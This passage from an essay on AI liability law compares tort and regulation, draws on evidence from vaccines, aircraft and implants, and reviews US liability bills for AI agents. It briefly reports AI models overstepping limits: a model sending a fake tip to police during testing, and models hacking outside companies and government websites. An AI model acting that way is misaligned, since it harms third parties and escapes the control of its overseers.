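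Other critics prefer regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until regulators can act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly, because it makes developers bear risks they now impose on others. Liability also doesn't require officials to know in advance which precautions work. Weil has the stronger argument for ordinary injuries, where claims are frequent enough for companies to learn from them. A regulator seems more useful against a disaster that has never happened, since it can stop a dangerous release without waiting for a smaller accident.

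### Evidence from other industries

Economic theory can predict how liability changes incentives, but *The Law and Economics of Products Liability* (Hylton, 2013) concludes that only empirical work can show whether the system does more good than harm. The evidence comes mostly from older industries, and it doesn't support the simple claim that liability stops innovation.

In a 1993 study, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. Higher liability costs were associated with more product research at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. One likely reason for the increase is that companies facing lawsuits look for safer designs.

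Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found something similar in medicine. In a 2017 study, they compared American states that limited malpractice damages at different times. Patents for medical devices fell by about 14% after a state introduced such limits, apparently because doctors who faced less liability had less need for safer equipment. If AI deployers were liable for bad outputs, they might likewise pay more for reliable models and better filters.

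Very high liability costs can raise prices and drive companies out of a market, as happened with vaccines. By 1986, one manufacturer was charging $11.40 for a dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, including $8 for liability, and several companies had left the market. Congress created a fund that pays for recognised vaccine injuries without proof of fault, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. Vaccination also protects people who don't pay for it, so Hylton's theory supports easing the manufacturers' liability. The fund would be hard to copy for AI, because it relies on a list of known injuries and a record of who received each dose.

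Small aircraft are a less clear case. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, but recessions and a large supply of used planes also hurt sales. In 1994, Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared planes before and after they reached that age, and found in 2012 that accidents became less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they had less chance of compensation. Some chatbot users might do the same, but bystanders don't have that control over the risk.

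DuPont is the closest parallel to an AI provider. In the 1980s a company called Vitek made jaw implants that each contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. Many of the implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent millions of dollars on them, and stopped supplying manufacturers of permanent implants. Other material suppliers also withdrew. Galasso and Luo found in a 2022 study that implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such claims.

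A provider that earns three cents from an answer could make the same calculation as DuPont. But implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, whereas selling access to models is central to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Those companies therefore have much more reason to improve the product or raise its price before withdrawing it. They can also update a model already in use within days, which isn't possible with an implant in a patient's jaw. Providers are more likely to refuse particular customers than to leave the market, and a small retailer that can't buy insurance might be among the first to lose its AI assistant.

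## What rules would bind benefit and burden together, and who supports them?

If liability led AI companies to drop small retailers as customers, as DuPont dropped implant makers, the retailers would lose a useful tool. Whether that happens depends partly on how the law divides the cost of harmful outputs. The table compares four designs that would move more of that cost to the companies that benefit from the outputs, and a fifth that would excuse a company from it in return for safety measures or disclosure.

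| Design | Who pays | Who is protected | Cost of running it | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that contracts cannot waive | Whoever tort or contract law already makes liable | Customers mainly | Low, since courts apply it in ordinary lawsuits | Recover the money through an indemnity, or refuse risky customers |
| Loss shares that match revenue shares | Everyone who takes a share of sales | The business partner | Moderate, with audits and disputes over cause | Rename the share as a fee |
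| Joint liability, divided later by control | Any liable company the victim chooses | Victims, even if one company is bankrupt | High, since the companies may sue each other afterwards | Hold few assets in the company that could be sued |
| Compulsory insurance or a levy-funded scheme | All covered companies | Victims with eligible injuries | High to set up, lower per claim | Operate from abroad or under-report sales |
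| Immunity in return for safety or disclosure | The victim, or whoever else is liable | Companies that meet the conditions | Low, unless somebody checks the safety measures | Publish documents without making the product safer |

### Duties that contracts cannot waive

The simplest rule would stop companies from using their contract terms to escape claims that the law gives people. Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act*, a Senate bill that would classify AI systems as products, would make a contract term unenforceable if it waives a right, rules out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm the bill covers. This would apply to contracts between businesses as well as to consumer terms, and the bill counts financial loss as harm.

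In an earlier example, a business paid a provider $60,000 in fees and lost $2 million because of a faulty output. If it had a claim under the bill, a judge would have to decide whether a cap at 3% of the loss is unreasonable. The bill gives no figure, so establishing which caps are safe could take years of litigation.

The bill also has no rule against a deployer's promise to indemnify a developer. In the laundry-room case, the provider could pay the neighbour the full $100,000, collect it from the retailer, and argue that the indemnity limited nobody's liability. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme AI risks, would close this gap. It would void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most powerful general-purpose models.

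The model bill covers only catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. One neighbour's injury is far below that threshold, but the threshold can also be met over any 12-month period. If 50 retailers used the same model and its cleaning advice seriously injured ten people at each within a year, the total would reach 500, and the neighbour might have a claim if a court counted those injuries together.

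Small deployers have the most to gain from rules like these. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023), a review of five developers' terms, argues that smaller businesses probably lack the bargaining power to change them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* lists endorsements from the children's group Fairplay, the AI company Bria AI and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. Trial lawyers have a financial interest, because liability caps and class-action bans make many cases too small to be worth bringing.

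Providers can object that a ban on liability caps would make every customer pay for the riskiest ones. A legislature could largely answer that objection by banning caps only for consumers and for physical injuries, while leaving large companies free to negotiate over financial losses.

### A share of the losses to match a share of the sales

Tying an AI company's share of liability to its share of revenue could start as a contract term. Suppose an AI company receives 5% of a drug's $1 billion annual sales, or $50 million, plus a $2 million annual fee. The drug injures patients, whose claims reach $400 million. Under such a term, the AI company would reimburse the manufacturer for 5% of the claims, or $20 million. If the contract instead capped its liability at the annual fee, excluding royalties, it would pay at most $2 million. If the patients could sue it directly under joint liability,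 it could have to pay all $400 million and then try to recover most of that from the manufacturer.

The difference matters most if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The table shows a case in which a court assigns 10% of the responsibility to the AI company. In the bankruptcy columns, the manufacturer has only $150 million left, and everything it has or recovers goes to patients.

| Rule | AI company pays, manufacturer solvent | AI company pays, manufacturer bankrupt | Patients receive, manufacturer bankrupt |
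|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at the annual fee | $2 million | $2 million | $152 million |
| Matching clause | $20 million | $20 million | $170 million |
| Joint liability | $40 million | $250 million | $400 million |

Even with the matching clause, the AI company keeps $30 million of that year's royalty. Its 5% of sales also understates its share of the profit, because the manufacturer has to pay for making and selling the drug out of its 95%. If those costs are $600 million, the drug makes a profit of $400 million before the royalty, and the AI company takes 12.5% of that. If it had to cover the same share of the losses, it would owe $50 million, the whole year's royalty.

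A matching clause would add little to the price. If claims on this scale had a 2% chance of arising in any year, the clause would cost the AI company an average of $400,000 a year, which the company could recover by raising its royalty from 5% to 5.04%.

The clause is harder to enforce than to price. If it covers only losses that the model's output caused, the manufacturer has to trace the injuries back to the model. But the model may have suggested a molecule that chemists then altered, doctors tested in trials and a regulator approved. The royalty is due on every sale, without proof that the output caused the sale. To match it, the clause would have to cover losses without proof that the output caused them. The AI company could reasonably object to paying for a contaminated batch, but the contract could exclude manufacturing errors and still not require proof of what the model contributed.

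The AI company could also avoid its share of the losses by replacing the royalty with a flat licence fee. A fee of $50 million a year would bring in the same money, but the company's share of sales, and therefore of losses, would be zero. A law could count every payment from the manufacturer, whatever the contract calls it, but that would also make the landlord and the laboratory suppliers liable. The same problem led English courts to abandon the rule in *Waugh v Carver*. A narrower law could count only payments that depend on sales or that the parties calculated from expected sales, though the parties could easily hide those expectations.

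The clause also does little for victims, who are not parties to it. If the manufacturer went bankrupt, the $20 million would normally go to all of its creditors. The contract could let patients claim the money directly or put it in a trust for them, but neither company has much reason to insist on that, and they could agree to drop the clause before anyone was hurt.

Manufacturers and other deployers have the most reason to want matching clauses, which would barely affect a small developer that charges a flat fee. None of the federal bills discussed here would require them. Revenue would also be a poor basis for a general law because some harm happens before a company sells anything. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Anthropic disclosed its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. A model in testing may have no revenue,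 so a matching rule would leave anyone the model hurt without compensation.

### Joint liability, divided later by control

Joint liability lets victims collect before the companies settle who controlled what. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, every frontier developer in the chain would be strictly liable for all the harm from a catastrophe. A developer that paid more than its share could then recover from the others according to how much each had contributed to the harm. Deployers, distributors and end users would be exempt.

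The AI LEAD Act divides liability differently. If the hardware retailer used the assistant as the provider intended, the court would dismiss the retailer from the case, so long as the provider was in court and could pay. If the retailer had changed the system's purpose or design in a way the provider neither authorised nor expected, the retailer would be liable as a developer. An instruction to recommend two products wherever possible might not be a big enough change to make the retailer liable. The provider could then owe the whole $100,000 for an error the retailer helped to cause.

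Where both contributed, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which mixes joint and several liability with proportionate liability. If the provider were 70% responsible and the retailer bankrupt, the neighbour would collect $100,000 under joint and several liability but $70,000 under proportionate liability.

If the provider is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the retailer can be made to pay everything in its place, even if the retailer did nothing wrong. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would then let the retailer seek repayment from the provider, but a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth only a few cents on the dollar. The sponsors could defend the rule by arguing that the retailer, unlike the neighbour, chose the provider.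 A small retailer could answer that it had no way to examine an AI company's finances.

The stand-in rule may also reach further than its sponsors want. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system, including for "personal" use. Read literally, that definition could make the shopper who asked a chatbot about mould liable in place of the chatbot company if the company went bankrupt. A judge would probably resist that result, and Congress could prevent it by limiting the rule to businesses.

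Large providers have the strongest objection to joint liability. In the drug example, the AI company was 10% responsible but paid $250 million because its partner had no money. Without joint liability, however, patients who did nothing wrong would bear the bankrupt company's share. Many American states compromise by imposing joint liability only on defendants whose share of fault exceeds a threshold, often about 50%. With a 50% threshold, the AI company would pay $40 million and the patients would receive $210 million less.

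Developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, object for a different reason: they can't monitor how people use a model or recall it. The model bill would still make them strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by altered versions. The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which excludes nearly all volunteers and universities. A company that spends that much on training can afford to test a model before releasing it.

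The AI LEAD Act is harder on small open-weight developers. Its definition of a developer has no size threshold and, unlike the European directive, no exception for volunteers. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, but a student who released a small model could still be liable for a defect in the original.

### Compulsory insurance or a shared fund

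Joint liability still leaves victims without full compensation if every defendant is bankrupt. The AI LEAD Act doesn't require companies to carry insurance, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't list insurance among its model bill's key provisions. A start-up with $10 million could therefore be strictly liable for $1 billion in harm and pay at most 1% of it.

Compulsory insurance would set money aside before harm occurs. Gabriel Weil supports it and would require more cover as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. The main obstacle is that insurers may be unwilling to provide it, since they have been adding AI exclusions to ordinary policies. A legal requirement would bring them many new customers, but they would have to set premiums based on few past claims. Start-ups that specialise in AI cover would have more reason to welcome the requirement than insurers that could face thousands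 of claims from one flawed model.

The other option is a levy that pays for a compensation fund. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. A 0.5% levy on that revenue would raise $100 million a year, enough to compensate 1,000 people with injuries like the neighbour's. Victims wouldn't have to show which company was at fault, or wait for one company to sue another.

People claiming from a fund would still have to show that an AI output had hurt them. That is fairly easy when someone has inhaled chlorine gas after following instructions in a saved chat, but much harder when somebody blames a chatbot for depression or a failed business. A fund could start by covering a short list of physical injuries and leave everything else to the courts. Some victims might be worse off than under tort law if the scheme paid fixed sums and took away their right to sue, as the French scheme for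 workplace accidents did in 1898. Victims' groups and trial lawyers would have good reason to oppose that version.

A flat levy charges careful and careless companies the same rate, so the fund would need to raise the rate for companies with bad records. That requires inspectors or reliable claims data. Small developers would probably prefer a levy on revenue to compulsory insurance, because an insurer may charge a minimum premium that a company with few sales can't afford. A volunteer who releases an open-weight model and earns no revenue would pay nothing into the fund, but people hurt by the model could still draw on it, so companies that charge for AI would be subsidising those that give it away.

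### Immunity in return for disclosure

Other proposals would reduce companies' liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product to serve a client. In return, a developer would have to publish the main instructions that govern the model's behaviour and a model card that describes how it trained and tested the model. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and keep the information up to date. According to NBC News, the bill gives no immunity for reckless or wilful misconduct and doesn't cover self-driving vehicles.

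Lummis's office argued that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools." This argument has some merit, because a doctor can examine the patient, which the AI company cannot, and usually carries malpractice insurance. The bill would also give doctors information that companies might otherwise withhold.

But suppose an AI tool misses a tumour because its developer was careless in testing it, and the patient loses $500,000. The patient could sue the doctor, but the doctor would win if relying on the tool was reasonable. The bill would protect the developer, which was negligent but not reckless. The patient would then bear the whole loss even though the developer was at fault. If a court found the doctor negligent, the doctor's insurer would have to pay for the developer's mistake too, so doctors and their insurers have reason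 to oppose the bill. The bill doesn't appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless both pass it first.

Illinois bill SB 3444 offered a similar exchange for much larger harms. According to press reports in April 2026, OpenAI supported the bill, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The shield would have applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill.

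The Illinois bill and the Future of Life Institute's model bill use almost the same threshold for opposite purposes. A careless company whose model contributed to 99 deaths would face ordinary claims under either. At 100 deaths, the model bill would make it strictly liable, while the Illinois bill would have excused it. A liability cap with a fund behind it, like the one for nuclear power, would address the best argument for the excuse, which is that no company could pay for such a disaster. Complete immunity would leave victims with nothing from the company.

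SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. By October 2026, Illinois had instead enacted legislation centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

An immunity benefits the public only as much as its conditions do. Publishing a report costs a large company very little, and the report can be accurate even if the model it describes is dangerous. A legislature could require an independent audit instead, and auditors may soon be available because the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The AI LEAD Act takes a more cautious approach. It treats a product that breaks a safety rule as defective for the risks the rule addresses. A company that follows the rule can use its compliance as evidence but may still lose in court.

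The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a governance blueprint that includes liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". The institute considers this liability essential if breaches of the blueprint's other duties are to have consequences, but notes that the blueprint states it only as a principle, so the standard still has to be written.

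Companies can also seek exemptions without offering anything in return. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. Anthropic opposed the Illinois immunity, but it also circulated a draft federal safety bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than a rival House bill and could make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

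### The developer-liability bills in Congress

Most newer federal proposals concern AI agents and came after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites. On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on such attacks. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley called AI agents a product and said their makers should be responsible if reckless design shut down a hospital emergency room or a bank. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that state tort law and consumer protection law could already apply. He still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, partly because hacking laws, which lawmakers wrote with human defendants in mind, may require proof of intent.

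The table shows where the main liability proposals stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin, Hawley) | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system | Introduced in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Developers and users, for hacking by agents | Announced in September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers, for harm their agents cause | Discussion draft of October 2026 |
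| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Developers, for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

Reports of the Hawley–Murphy bill differ on its status and on when developers would be liable. Roll Call described it as forthcoming, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on the same day that the senators had introduced it. Roll Call said developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, but according to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. The standard matters because a company can be careless without being reckless, so someone whose business an AI agent shut down would have a much better chance of winning a lawsuit under a test of reasonable care.

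The CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) would go further. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on 7 October (Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. Also on 7 October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

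Celeste Maloy, a House Republican, is one of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts the later draft among three serious frontier AI bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. The draft's liability rule covers a model's unintended actions against third parties. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer plainly fits. The chlorine advice may not, since the model only answered a question and the shopper mixed the products. A provider could argue that the rule was meant for agents that act on their own. If that argument succeeded, the neighbour would again have to argue about negligence and defects.

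The Trump administration also says it wants AI companies to be liable, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, consider existing liability laws more effective than new rules. Eastland also found few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful its developer must be. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, leaving nobody liable under existing law. If Weil is right, relying on existing law would leave some victims without a claim.

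Several Republicans at the September hearing worried about falling behind China. That is some reason to oppose rules so costly that companies stop developing models, but a much weaker reason to oppose liability for injuries in the United States, which would also apply to Chinese products sold there. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits. This would make it possible to sue a Chinese company, but victims might still struggle to collect, and people could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded.

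OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the hearing, according to Hawley. The company told Roll Call that it wanted to work with Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but took no position on liability. Liability isn't every safety group's first priority. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, demanded, at a minimum, binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws, but did not ask for new liability rules.

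AI liability laws have been hard to pass. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state bills then shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Regulation and liability can also work together, since courts can measure a company against a safety standard.

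Another possible bargain would give AI providers uniform rules in exchange for more liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a Senate draft that would let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties, while overriding state AI regulation. Providers might accept more lawsuits to avoid following fifty sets of rules. Victims would gain a federal claim but could lose protections such as the duty New Jersey is considering. Whether they benefited overall would depend on how much state law the draft displaced.

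Europeans are debating what to do now that the Commission has dropped its AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new directive. A new directive would most help people with purely financial losses, which the EU's product liability rules don't cover.
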